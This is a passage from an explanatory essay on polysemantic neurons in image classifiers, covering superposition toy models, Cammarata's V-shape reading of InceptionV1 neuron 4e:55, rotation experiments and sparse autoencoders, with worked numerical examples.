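The bells and trucks are weaker evidence of a mixture than they appear. The wider selection came from the top 1,000 of 50,000 photographs, and the full set has only about 50 for each of the 1,000 categories. Even a perfect ostrich detector would have about 950 photographs from other categories in its top 1,000. The network's output neuron for "ostrich" had leopards and lizards in its selection. A photograph can rank in the top 1,000 without exciting the neuron strongly. The turtles and divers are better evidence because they were among the top 15.

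### Mixed neurons in ResNet-50

Most of the recent examples, like the neuron for clocks and cauliflowers, come from ResNet-50. In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) examined all 2,048 neurons in the layer before the output. One responds to lipstick and boars. Neuron 1381 responds to printed letters and orcas, neuron 915 to badgers and to the ketchup and mustard on hot dogs, and neuron 916 to pairs of dogs and to bird wings. Others have a single obvious theme, such as chains (neuron 1) or seashores (neuron 160).

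For each neuron, the researchers took the 100 test photographs that excited it most and cropped them to the part responsible. They found that different kinds of crop excite the neuron through different neurons in the previous layer, which allowed them to split the neuron. This is stronger evidence than the photographs alone, but all of it comes from the strongest 100 images, and the researchers did not add optimized or drawn ones.

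To compare neurons, Dreyer and colleagues used CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, which turns each crop into a list of numbers. Crops with similar content get similar lists. The researchers sorted each neuron's crops into two groups and calculated

separation = average distance between groups − average distance within groups

Suppose the crops for one neuron show lipsticks and boars, with an average distance of 9 between the groups and 4 within them, so the separation is 5. For a neuron whose crops all show chains, the distances might be 5 and 4, a separation of only 1. The second result is still above zero because the procedure always makes two groups, and even similar pictures differ a little. Only a large separation suggests a mixture, and there is no natural threshold for what counts as large.

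Dreyer and colleagues judged that a few hundred of the 2,048 neurons showed a clearly larger improvement from grouping, and that most neurons respond to a single thing. Yet when they drew five neurons at random to illustrate the range, they described three as polysemantic. If 300 of the 2,048 were polysemantic, a random five would include three or more only about once in 40 draws. The sample is tiny, but the more likely explanation is that people looking at the pictures apply a looser standard than one that counts only the few hundred neurons with the largest separations. The estimated prevalence therefore depends on the standard used.

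Grouping helped less in ResNet-34, which has 512 neurons in the corresponding layer. Dreyer and colleagues thought this might indicate less polysemanticity there, but left the comparison between networks for later work.

Depth seems to matter in ResNet-50 as well. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) scores neurons by multiplying three quantities: how cleanly the images that activate a neuron most strongly fall into clusters, how well those clusters match labelled categories, and how different the clusters' meanings are according to CLIP. Because the score is a product, a neuron must score high on all three to rank as polysemantic. Later layers scored substantially higher. This agrees with the impressions from InceptionV1, though the category-matching quantity may favour later layers by design,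 since neurons near the output are more likely to respond to whole objects that have a category name.

Both measures also depend on CLIP's measure of similarity, which can be misleading. In Dreyer and colleagues' study, neuron 271 responds to toy windmills and to dogs' ears, which CLIP places far apart, as most people probably would. The researchers concluded that the neuron seems to detect the triangular shapes in both, and that CLIP had separated images that the network treats alike. They asked whether the aim should be to separate images that look different or images that the network treats differently.

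## The view that unrelated features share neurons to save room

On the superposition account, cats and cars share neuron 4e:55 but, as it appears, have nothing relevant in common. This account became the leading explanation of polysemantic neurons, although Cammarata now rejects it for InceptionV1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, still presents it and describes polysemanticity as not necessarily a failure of training.

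### Why sharing might cost little

The argument starts from the premise that a network has fewer neurons than features it could use. Layer mixed4e has 832 neurons, but Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a general vision network could benefit from a feature for every species of plant and animal and every manufactured object. They assume that features are sparse, meaning that most are absent from most inputs. Few positions in a photograph contain a dog head, and most don't even contain a horizontal edge. They also assume that features differ in importance, which is how much representing a feature reduces the network's error. A detector for floppy ears helps a great deal in a classification contest with a hundred kinds of dog, while many other features would barely help.

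A neuron reserved for a rare feature outputs zero almost all the time. One neuron can represent two features that never occur together, provided that later layers can distinguish which is present. Olah and colleagues suggested that this sharing saves neurons for more important tasks.

When unrelated features share a neuron, later layers can still distinguish them by combining the activations of several neurons. Two features don't interfere if their directions are perpendicular, but a layer of n neurons has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions. If the cosine similarity between any two directions only has to stay below some small limit, the number that fit grows exponentially with n. Directions chosen at random typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√n. This is 0.71 for two neurons but only 0.035 for 832, which is about two degrees from perpendicular.

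The small overlaps cause errors called interference. With overlaps of 0.035, a feature present at strength 1 produces a false reading of about 0.035 for each of the others. Random overlaps partly cancel, so ten features present at once produce a false reading of about 0.11, and a hundred produce about 0.35. Interference stays small only if few features are present at a time, in which case a ReLU can remove it. With a constant of −0.2 inside the ReLU, a false reading of 0.11 becomes 0, while a true reading of 1 becomes 0.8.

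The exponential number of directions overstates how many features a layer can use, because the more features it stores, the more are present at once. Elhage and colleagues used a limit from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering long, mostly zero lists from fewer measurements. If each feature is present in a fraction p of inputs, the limit on the number of features grows only in proportion to the number of neurons, and it rises as p shrinks, roughly as 1/(p · log(1/p)). Making features ten times rarer, from 1 input in 100 to 1 in 1,000, raises the limit nearly sevenfold.

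### Two dogs and a car

A later neuron can separate features that share neurons. Suppose neurons d₁ and d₂ detect two kinds of dog that never appear together, so a dog produces either (1, 0) or (0, 1). The network has no neuron left for cars, so a car adds 0.8 to both. A neuron in the next layer computes ReLU(d₁ + d₂ − 1), which is 0 for either dog alone and 0.6 for a car alone.

| What is present | d₁ | d₂ | ReLU(d₁ + d₂ − 1) |
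|---|---|---|---|
| First kind of dog | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second kind of dog | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Car and first kind of dog | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Both kinds of dog | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The later neuron responds to the car but not to either dog alone, so d₁ and d₂ together represent three features. Another neuron can detect the first kind of dog by computing ReLU(d₁ − d₂), which is 1 for that dog and 0 for the other dog or a car. Someone who looked at the photographs that activate d₁ would find dogs and cars, and would call the neuron polysemantic.

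The arrangement fails when features that share a neuron appear together. If a car and a dog appear together, the car neuron outputs 1.6 instead of 0.6. If both dogs appear without a car, it outputs 1, which is still more than a car produces. In a convolutional layer, these mistakes happen only when both things affect the same position, so a dog in one corner of a photograph and a car in the opposite corner may not interfere. Neurons deep in the network cover large patches of the image, so interference is more likely there.

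### The toy-model experiment

The example has weights chosen by hand. To find out whether training produces such arrangements, Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks on invented data. Each input is a list of n numbers, x₁ to xₙ, one for each feature. A number is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list x into a shorter list h of m numbers and then tries to rebuild it:

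h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column Wᵢ of the weight array W is the direction that stores feature i. Wᵀ contains the same weights with rows and columns exchanged, so the network reads each feature along the direction in which it stored it. The constants b can be negative, which lets the ReLU remove noise. Training reduces the loss

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. An error of a given size costs more if the feature matters more.

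One experiment had 20 features and 5 dimensions, and each feature was 30 percent less important than the one before. A network without a ReLU always kept the five most important features in perpendicular directions and dropped the other 15. A network with a ReLU did the same when every feature was always present. As features became rarer, it stored more than five by having them share dimensions, beginning with the less important ones, until all the features shared. In a smaller experiment with five features and two dimensions, the network stored two features when they were always present and four when each was absent 80 percent of the time. At 90 percent, it stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

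The ReLU makes the difference because it removes half of the interference. If feature i alone is present, at full strength, the loss is

Iᵢ (1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

The first term is the error in rebuilding the feature, and the second is the error from false readings for all the others. With the ReLU, a negative overlap Wⱼ·Wᵢ adds nothing to the loss, whereas without it an overlap of −0.5 would add as much as one of 0.5. This is why the first features to share did so in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

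This formula ignores inputs with several features present, but such inputs quickly become rare as each feature becomes less frequent. With 20 features that are each present 1 percent of the time, about 82 percent of inputs contain none of them, 17 percent contain one, and less than 2 percent contain two or more.

### When a feature is dropped, shares, or gets its own dimension

The simplest case has two features and one dimension. Elhage and colleagues compared three pairs of weights: (1, 0), which drops the second feature; (0, 1), which drops the first; and (1, −1), which stores both in opposite directions. With (1, −1) the network stores h = x₁ − x₂ and reads the features as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). Both readings are exact if only one feature is present. If x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.5, then h = 0.2, the readings are 0.2 and 0, and each is wrong by 0.5. The error in each reading always equals the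 smaller of the two feature values.

Let p be the probability that a feature is present, give the first feature an importance of 1 and the second an importance of I, and set the constants b to zero. The average losses are then

- Ip/3 for dropping the second feature
- p/3 for dropping the first
- p²(1 + I)/6 for sharing

The loss from sharing contains p² where the other losses contain p, because sharing causes an error only when both features are present. The table gives the losses for three cases.

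| p | Importance of second feature | Drop second | Drop first | Share | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.017 | 0.167 | 0.046 | Drop second |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0033 | 0.033 | 0.0018 | Share |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1.67 | 0.167 | 0.46 | Second gets the dimension |

In this simplified calculation, a feature a tenth as important as the other is worth storing only if both are present less than about 18 percent of the time. Above that, the damage to the more important feature outweighs the benefit of storing the less important one.

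The trained networks behaved similarly. Elhage and colleagues varied the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10 and trained ten networks for each combination of importance and sparsity. Most changes from one outcome to another were abrupt, and they compared these to ice turning into water. Tom McGrath of DeepMind, commenting on their work, solved this case exactly without the constants and found a fourth outcome. When both features are common and important, the network may store them in the same direction with nearly equal weights, so they can't be distinguished. McGrath also found that one of the transitions is gradual.

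### Toy networks with neurons

The compressed list h in these experiments doesn't pass through a ReLU, so its individual entries have no special role. Rotating all the directions together would leave the network's output unchanged. To study neurons, the researchers added a ReLU to the compressed layer and trained networks with ten features and five neurons.

When features were present at least half the time, each neuron stored one feature. When they were present about 20 to 50 percent of the time, the three most important features each had their own neuron, and the next three shared the remaining two. One of those last three excited both neurons, and each of the other two excited one neuron and inhibited the other. The ReLU removes the negative values, so the activations have the same pattern as the two dogs and the car. When features were present 4 percent of the time or less, each of the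 ten features corresponded to a pair of neurons, and five neurons form exactly ten pairs.

Copying an input doesn't require a ReLU in the middle, however, and these networks tended to find ways around it, so the researchers gave another network a task that does require one. It had to output the absolute values of 100 numbers between −1 and 1 using 40 neurons. Computing an absolute value as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) takes two neurons, so without sharing the network could handle only 20 of the 100 numbers. Every neuron was pure when features were present 30 percent of the time, a few were slightly mixed at 10 percent, and all were highly mixed at 0.1 percent. Superposition can therefore support at least one simple calculation as well as storage.

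At intermediate levels, pure and polysemantic neurons existed in the same layer, as they appear to in InceptionV1. Many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. The inputs that most excited such a neuron would nearly all contain the first feature, so a label based on them would miss the rest. By contrast, the optimized images for 4e:55 showed both cats and cars.

The account also predicts that features sharing a neuron should seldom occur together. When Elhage and colleagues generated features that never occurred together, training tended to store them in opposite directions. It gave features that always occurred together perpendicular directions where there was room. Cats and cars could plausibly share a neuron on this view because they seldom appear in the same patch of a photograph, whereas eyes and fur should stay separate. But many pairs of things seldom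 appear together, so the prediction narrows the choice without explaining why this neuron combines cats with cars rather than, for instance, pianos.

### From invented features to photographs

The toy networks show that ordinary training can produce superposition. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced some of the main results. The Redwood group also found that the conditions under which features share neurons depend heavily on which activation function, such as ReLU, the network uses.

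The toy experiments don't establish that InceptionV1 uses superposition. The researchers wrote the list of features for those experiments themselves, so they could count how many the network stored. Nobody has such a list for mixed4e, so nobody can directly check whether the layer stores more than 832 features, or know how rare and important they are. The toy loss also rewards the network for rebuilding every feature on the list, while InceptionV1's training rewards it for choosing among 1,000 categories, which it can do without representing every plant and manufactured object in the world. The toy experiments assume the shortage of neurons that the argument depends on, though such a shortage is plausible for an image classifier.

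Elhage and colleagues expected superposition and the mixture of pure and polysemantic neurons to carry over to real networks. They were much less sure about the pentagons and other shapes, some of which seemed to them "too elegant to be true".

The best evidence for this view from InceptionV1 is that polysemantic neurons become more common in later layers. Later features, such as floppy ears, are rarer than edges, and the toy networks mixed features more when the features were rarer. The pattern fits the view, but researchers had noticed it before they built the toy networks, so it wasn't a prediction that could have failed. It also has other possible causes, and Cammarata blames design faults that affect the network's deeper layers.

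### Superposition without polysemantic neurons, and the reverse

The hypothetical neurons A, B and C described earlier were polysemantic without superposition, because they mixed three features across three neurons. In the extreme case, every neuron in a layer responds to every feature, but the features' directions are all perpendicular, so a later layer can recover each feature without error.

Superposition can occur without polysemantic neurons in a representation that has no neurons in the relevant sense. Word embeddings are lists of numbers that represent words, and no ReLU acts on their individual entries. They may store more features than they have entries, but the entries are no more meaningful than any other directions, so it makes little sense to ask whether one is polysemantic. In a layer like mixed4e, where a ReLU acts on each neuron, superposition does imply polysemantic neurons,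 because if the layer stored 1,000 features, they couldn't each have their own neuron among its 832.

A neuron can also respond to many different objects without being polysemantic. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, illustrates this with 16 objects, made from four shapes in four colours, and neurons that are either on or off. A network could use 16 neurons, one for each object, or eight, one for each colour and one for each shape. With eight, the network represents each object as a combination of features, and the "red" neuron responds to four objects but has a single meaning. The network could also use only four neurons, because four on-off neurons have 16 possible settings. Each neuron would then be on for eight objects, which need not have anything in common.

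The four-neuron code saves the most room but can represent only one object at a time. If one object turns on the first neuron and another turns on the second, together they produce the pattern for a third object, much as two dogs produced a false car. Olah concludes that letting features combine freely leaves less room to pack in more of them. Features can share neurons to the extent that most combinations never occur.

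### One weight for 25 connections

If features share neurons, the weights become hard to interpret. In the example with the dogs and the car, the weight from d₁ to the car neuron is 1. A researcher who had labelled d₁ "dog" would conclude that the network uses dogs as evidence of cars. But one dog alone does not activate the car neuron, which exceeds its threshold only when d₂ is also active.

Black and colleagues describe a similar case in which one neuron responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and another to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. Together they can activate a car neuron, although each also responds to things unrelated to cars. Neither neuron's weight to the car neuron shows this on its own.

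Olah and colleagues count 25 connections between two neurons that each have five meanings. Some of these connections may be useful to the network, such as one from wheels to cars, while others are side effects that further neurons have to cancel. A path through three such neurons can be read in 125 ways.

For this reason Olah and colleagues called polysemantic neurons a major challenge to their programme of explaining networks through neurons and weights. They hoped either to train networks without such neurons or to "unfold" a network into a larger one in which every feature has its own neuron. In the toy networks, Elhage and colleagues could remove superposition by penalizing activity in the compressed layer, but the loss rose. In most later work, researchers took the unfolding approach and searched trained networks for the features' directions, often with sparse autoencoders.

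Finding the directions doesn't fully solve the problem with the weights, since two features can appear to be connected by a weight only because they share neurons. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call such weights a central issue for moving from explaining a network's response to one input to explaining how it works in general.

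## The view that the neurons were misread

Superposition alone doesn't explain why neuron 4e:55 responds to cats and cars in particular. Cammarata attributes this to a shape that cats' faces share with the fronts of cars. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which Cammarata presents as an "informal research essay and working hypothesis", argues that researchers misread the best-known examples of arbitrary packing. In its account, some neurons, including 4e:55, respond to a single pattern that nobody had recognized. Others do respond to several things, but a chain of small steps during training connects those things.

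### Neuron 4e:55 as a detector of V shapes

Two Chinese technology outlets described the new reading of 4e:55 the day after the essay appeared. The longer account, *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (2026) from 雷峰网 (Leiphone), lists the pointed faces of foxes, the pointed fronts of cars, flames, and the V-shaped jets of water from fireboats. DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026) describes the shape as a sharp V that spreads outward, and adds that Cammarata examined the neuron's connections to the layers before and after it.

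The flames and jets are the most persuasive evidence. They have no whiskers, fur or shiny metal, so under the old reading they would be two more unrelated responses. The label "V shape" covers them as well as the cats and cars. It also fits the foxes in the 2017 optimized images well.

On this reading, 4e:55 is like the "red" neuron in Olah's example of coloured shapes, which responds to four objects but has one meaning. A later neuron could combine the V with fur to recognize a fox, or with metal to recognize a car.

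A list of V-shaped things that activate 4e:55 is good evidence that the neuron detects V shapes only if things without a V don't activate it. Fireboats are one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, so 4e:55 could also have come to respond to their water jets because the network had too few neurons to give the jets their own. Knowing what the neuron responds to least helps to decide between these explanations.

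### The negative pole

A neuron's negative pole is the set of inputs that push the sum fed into its ReLU furthest below zero. Leiphone reports that for 4e:55 these are round things, such as round faces, balls and wheels.

The ReLU replaces every negative sum with zero, so the neuron's output can't indicate to later layers that something is round. Roundness still affects the output, because it can cancel the evidence for a V. Suppose the neuron receives a measure of V shape, v, and a measure of roundness, r, and computes the sum 3v − 2r − 0.5. The values below are invented.

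| Image | v | r | Sum | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox face | 3 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Car front with round headlights | 3 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Clear sky | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Ball | 0 | 3 | −6.5 | 0 |
| Ball with a V painted on it | 2 | 3 | −0.5 | 0 |

Sorting photographs by activation puts the sky and the ball together among the zeros. Sorting by the sum separates them and puts the ball at the opposite end from a fox. The painted ball contains a fairly clear V, but its roundness keeps the neuron's activation at zero.

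Making an optimized image for the negative pole also requires the sum. Wherever the sum is below zero, small changes to the pixels leave the activation at zero, so its gradient is zero and the search has nothing to follow. If z(x) is the sum for image x, the computer instead repeats the step

new x = x − η · ∇z(x)

Cammarata had already used negative sums to study the curve detector 3b:379, but the published pictures of 4e:55 showed only what excites it.

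A coherent negative pole is evidence for a single pattern because a mixture of cats and cars has no obvious opposite. Wheels excite InceptionV1's car detectors, so they should not inhibit a neuron that detects cars in general. But they might inhibit a neuron for the *fronts* of cars, since wheels are most visible from the side. The network also has to distinguish balls and round faces from cats, so these could inhibit a neuron that helps to identify cats. The negative pole fits the V shape better than a mixture, but it doesn't rule the mixture out.

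### Why the old pictures contained whiskers

Olah and colleagues had argued against a shared feature because the optimized images contained whiskers, fur and shiny metal. Cammarata therefore has to explain how these details got into the images.

In Leiphone's account, the search for the highest activation takes shortcuts. The article compares this to reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted. ImageNet contains many cats and dogs, and their features are strong, so the image with the highest activation includes whiskers and fur along with the V. Researchers then mistook these additions for what the neuron detects.

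This could plausibly happen through the earlier neurons that feed into neuron 4e:55, some of which may detect pointed faces. If most pointed faces in the training photographs had fur, these earlier neurons may respond slightly more to a furry face than to a bare outline. The optimization would then add fur, which would excite these neurons and raise 4e:55's activation.

In that case the fur does affect 4e:55, if only a little, which is a problem for the strongest version of the claim. Leiphone quotes Cammarata as saying that the neuron doesn't recognize cats or cars at all. The old pictures fit the weaker claim better, that the V accounts for most of the activation.

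The abundance of animals also doesn't explain the shiny car fronts. The diversity term might explain them, since a car front is a common object with the right shape but looks unlike an animal.

Cammarata suspected the tools partly because of their history. The first optimized images, made in 2009, were psychedelic patterns. Later methods gave clearer pictures, and with each improvement some neurons that had looked confusing became easier to understand. That is a good reason to look again at the remaining cases. But better pictures don't always remove a mixture. VITAL's images for one ResNet-50 neuron still showed a mattress and a racing car.

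### Keeping the optimization close to real images

According to Leiphone, Cammarata's team changed the procedure by examining both poles of each neuron and adjusting the regularization to keep the optimization close to the activations that real images produce. Older forms of regularization mostly restrict the pixels, so an image can satisfy them and still excite neurons in combinations that no photograph would.

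A general way to write a constraint on activations is to have the computer maximize

a(x) − λ · d(x)

where a(x) is the neuron's activation, d(x) is the distance between the activations the image produces throughout the network and those typical of real images, and λ sets how much that distance counts. Suppose a plain pointed shape has an activation of 9 and a distance of 1, while the same shape covered in whiskers has an activation of 12 and a distance of 5. With λ = 1 the scores are 8 and 7, so the computer chooses the plain shape. With λ = 0.5 they are 8.5 and 9.5, and it chooses the whiskers.

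The result can therefore depend on λ. A researcher who adjusts λ until the picture looks coherent might remove a real response along with the artefacts. It would be safer to choose λ using neurons that are already well understood, such as the curve detectors, and then use the same value for 4e:55.

Nor can any such constraint show whether whiskers matter to 4e:55. It discourages whiskers around a headlight, because no photograph contains them, but it would not remove them from a cat. To find out whether they matter, researchers need images in which the shape and the details vary separately. Flames and jets have the shape without the details, so researchers would also need a cat's face with its whiskers and fur intact but its outline rounded off.

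### Recursive generalization

Cammarata accepts that many neurons respond to more than one thing, and attributes most of these cases to what the essay calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that detects one pattern starts to detect related patterns, and then others related to those, "the way a tree branch sprouts sub-branches".

The essay's example comes from a language model. A neuron that detected the letters "iy" grew to detect "diy", which contains those letters, and later "do it yourself", which means the same thing as "diy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would probably call the neuron polysemantic.

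Leiphone illustrates the same idea with images. A neuron might respond first to rapeseed flowers, then to other yellow things because of their colour, to balls because of their round shape, to dogs because they sometimes stand in rapeseed fields, and eventually to broccoli.

Cammarata traces the idea to a "forgotten subsection" of *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), by Goh, Cammarata, Voss and colleagues. That paper appeared before Cammarata had watched neurons grow during training.

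A neuron may look the same after training whether the network packed features into it arbitrarily or the neuron generalized, so it matters how its responses developed. If the network packs features arbitrarily, a new feature only has to avoid interfering with the old ones, but if the neuron generalizes, each new feature should resemble something that already excited it. Researchers can check this by saving copies of the network during training and recording what excites the neuron in each.

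Two neurons could both end up responding to "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself" but acquire these responses in different orders. If one acquired them in the order listed, each response after the first was related to an earlier one, so the responses form a chain. If the other acquired "do it yourself" second, the responses don't form a chain, because "do it yourself" has nothing in common with "iy", the only thing the neuron responded to at that point.

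Cammarata retrained InceptionV1's original architecture and followed the least legible neurons that turned up. They were, in the essay's words, "overgrowing locally into reasonable, adjacent territory". Choosing the least legible neurons makes this a harder test than choosing typical ones. (Other experiments, in which Cammarata changed the architecture or gave a layer far fewer neurons, address whether a shortage of neurons causes mixing.)

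But people are good at finding connections, so a judgement that two things are "adjacent" needs a comparison. One could show a judge what a neuron responded to at one stage of training, then ask which of two candidates it responded to next, with one candidate being the real response and the other taken from a different neuron. Picking the real one in 50 of 100 cases would be no better than chance, while picking it in 90 would be strong evidence for the chains.

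These histories also can't directly confirm the V shape, because channel 55 of layer mixed4e is a different detector in the retrained network. Cammarata's evidence about growth shows how neurons in this architecture can acquire several responses, but the case for the V depends on examining 4e:55 itself.

### When "one pattern" is too loose

A confusing neuron could always be tracking something its observers haven't thought of. A reader's comment on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a researcher who knows little thermodynamics and studies a direction that tracks entropy. The direction's value rises when the system gets warmer and also when two separate gases mix. The researcher concludes that the direction must be polysemantic, although it tracks only entropy.

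Entropy is a good explanation in this example because its definition determines which other changes should raise the value, including ones the researcher hasn't tried yet. Testing those changes could show that the explanation is wrong. "V shape" is much less definite, since ears, roofs, shirt collars and open books all contain two lines that meet at a point.

The cat legs in *Zoom In*'s list can form a V, but an upside-down one. They support the new reading if 4e:55 responds to a V in any orientation, but count against it if the neuron responds only to a V that opens upward. Neither press account mentions the legs. DeepTech describes a sharp V spreading outward, which narrows the shape somewhat, but it doesn't give an angle or an orientation.

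The photographs' value as evidence depends on how often people find a V in photographs generally. Suppose someone finds a V in 18 of the 20 photographs that most excite the neuron. That is strong support if the same person finds a V in only 6 of 20 random photographs, but almost none if they find a V in 17 of them. Cammarata's blind sorting of images for the curve detector guarded against this problem, but neither press account reports a similar count for 4e:55.

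Cammarata's team tested their descriptions of neurons in language models with a method that would also suit this case. According to DeepTech, one AI agent described what a neuron detects. A second agent, which couldn't see the neuron's weights or activations, used the description to write new text that should activate the neuron. In a related test, agents also wrote near misses, which were similar in meaning but should not activate it.

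For 4e:55, the new inputs could be drawings of Vs at various angles, slices of pizza and V-necked sweaters. The near misses could be Vs with rounded tips and cats with unusually round faces. If the drawings barely excited the neuron and the round-faced cats excited it strongly, "V shape" would be the wrong label. If researchers then redefined the V to include round-faced cats, no result could count against the label.

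The network could use superposition even if 4e:55 detects only Vs, so even a successful test would settle less than the essay's title suggests. Some other neurons in InceptionV1 look like real mixtures, such as conv2d1:44, which Gorton split with a sparse autoencoder. Cammarata distrusts such splits, and Leiphone reports that the sparse autoencoder features in Cammarata's experiments were several times broader than the original neurons.

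### Whether a chain still defeats a single label

Suppose "iy" accounts for 60 percent of a neuron's total activation, "diy" for 25 percent and "do it yourself" for 15 percent. The label "contains the letters iy" covers the first two, or 85 percent. To cover the rest, we have to add "do it yourself" to the label, which turns it into a list. The history explains why the neuron responds to all three, but it doesn't give us a single term for them.

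*Zoom In*'s definition of a polysemantic neuron doesn't settle how to classify such a case, because each response in a chain is related to the next, but the two ends may have nothing in common. A long enough chain can connect almost anything, so if the idea referred only to fully trained neurons, it would be as hard to refute as an explanation based on a vague V shape. It can be tested by checking the order in which the responses appear during training.

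Cammarata concedes that the number of neurons with one job depends on the threshold for "one thing" and on how many weak activations are counted. In a language model, for example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata doesn't think the exact count matters much, and considers it more important to know why things share a neuron.

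This view is a reasonable answer to the worry that networks are arbitrary, since a researcher who finds two related responses has some idea where to look for a third. But researchers wanted labels so they could read the weights, and a chain of related responses helps less with that. If a later neuron has a positive weight from the "iy" neuron, it might be using that neuron's response to the spelling or its response to home repairs, and the weight is the same in both cases. To find out which, a researcher has to look at the other neurons active at the same time.

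### Replies to the essay

When the essay appeared, DeepTech noted that nobody had independently reproduced its results and that superposition has its own theoretical and experimental support. Technical work since then has concentrated on language models. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper that Cammarata co-wrote, studies neurons in these models, as does a critical reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026).

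Other critics have objected to the essay as a whole. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks it stretches the word "readable" too far, as IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) reports. Neither article reports that they retested 4e:55, so the V-shape reading still depends on Cammarata's examination of the neuron. Cammarata acknowledges that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

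## The view that directions, not neurons, carry the meaning

The superposition account gives a reason for cats and cars to share neuron 4e:55, and Cammarata's account gives a shape they have in common. A third possibility is that the neuron doesn't need a label. If the network represents cats and cars as directions in the 832-dimensional space of mixed4e, channel 55 is only one coordinate of each, and we shouldn't expect a single neuron to describe what is in an image.

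Most practical work now follows this view. Shone and Dunlap (2026) observe in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that most interpretability tools rely on learned features or directions, and few on neurons.

### Random directions and rotated layers

The most radical version of the view is older than InceptionV1. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared single neurons with random directions. They took images from outside the training set and picked out the ones that most excited each neuron. They then did the same for random weighted sums of the layer's neurons. If φ(x) is the list of activations for image x and v is a list of random weights, they looked for the images with the largest

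φ(x) · v = v₁φ₁(x) + v₂φ₂(x) + …

On handwritten digits, the top images for one neuron shared a round stroke at the bottom, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. In AlexNet, the top photographs for random directions looked about as closely related as those for neurons. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that neurons are no better than random directions for inspecting a layer, and that the meaning lies in the space as a whole.

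They judged the similarity by eye and gave no scores. Some of their labels were loose, such as "upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke" for a single neuron. The comparison also used only the top few images. Images that look alike usually produce similar activations throughout a layer, so if one has the highest value along some direction, the others tend to have values nearly as high. The top images for almost any direction will therefore have something in common.

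Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, tested the claim on a whole set of labelled images. They matched neurons to concepts by checking whether the image regions that excite a neuron overlap with regions people had marked as, for example, a head. They counted how many different concepts had a matching neuron, then rotated the layer's axes at random and counted again.

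A rotation turns every axis into a mixture of neurons but loses no information. Suppose a layer has one neuron for cats and one for cars, so a cat produces (1, 0) and a car produces (0, 1). Rotating these by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The second axis now responds equally to cats and cars, but the two points are as far apart as before. If the next layer begins by reversing the rotation, the network's output stays the same.

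If random directions matched concepts as well as neurons do, rotating the axes would change which concepts had a match, but not how many. In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognize places, which has 256 neurons, rotation reduced the number of matched concepts by 80 percent. Smaller rotations had smaller effects. The number also fell in two other versions of AlexNet, one of them trained on ImageNet. When the researchers retrained the upper layers of one version, accuracy reached 51.9 percent with the original axes and 51.7 percent with rotated ones. The task therefore doesn't require features to line up with neurons, although ordinary training had lined up many of them.

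The experiment also suggests what went wrong in 2013. For some concepts, such as heads, the top images for the best direction in the rotated layer looked very consistent, but over the whole dataset that direction matched the concept less well than the best neuron did.

How well features line up with neurons also depends on the network's design. Batch normalization significantly reduced the number of matches in AlexNet, and Zhou and colleagues suspected that it lets the axes rotate more easily during training. PyTorch's version of InceptionV1 uses batch normalization, so its neurons may be harder to label than the original's.

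The rotation test is good evidence against the claim that all directions are equally interpretable, but it doesn't show that neurons are the best directions. In 256 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.06 with any particular feature, so it will almost never isolate one. A direction chosen to match a feature might isolate it better than a neuron does. Zhou and colleagues expected some concepts to align with combinations of several neurons.

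### Sparse autoencoders on InceptionV1

A sparse autoencoder searches for such directions by learning to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Here x is the list of activations at one position, b is a constant list, each dᵢ is a learned direction, and fᵢ(x) is the strength of that direction in x, which can't be negative. If every direction has length 1, training reduces

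‖x − reconstruction‖² + λ · (f₁(x) + f₂(x) + …)

The first term penalizes errors. The second, weighted by λ, penalizes the total strength, which pushes the autoencoder to use few directions at a time.

In the invented layer with neurons A, B and C, a cat face produced the activations (4, 4, 0). If each direction is a single neuron, rebuilding this list takes a strength of 4 for A and 4 for B, a total of 8. A single direction halfway between A and B, (0.71, 0.71, 0), rebuilds it with a strength of about 5.7. The smaller total gives a lower penalty, so training favours a direction for cats over the two mixed neurons. The same applies to cars and dogs.

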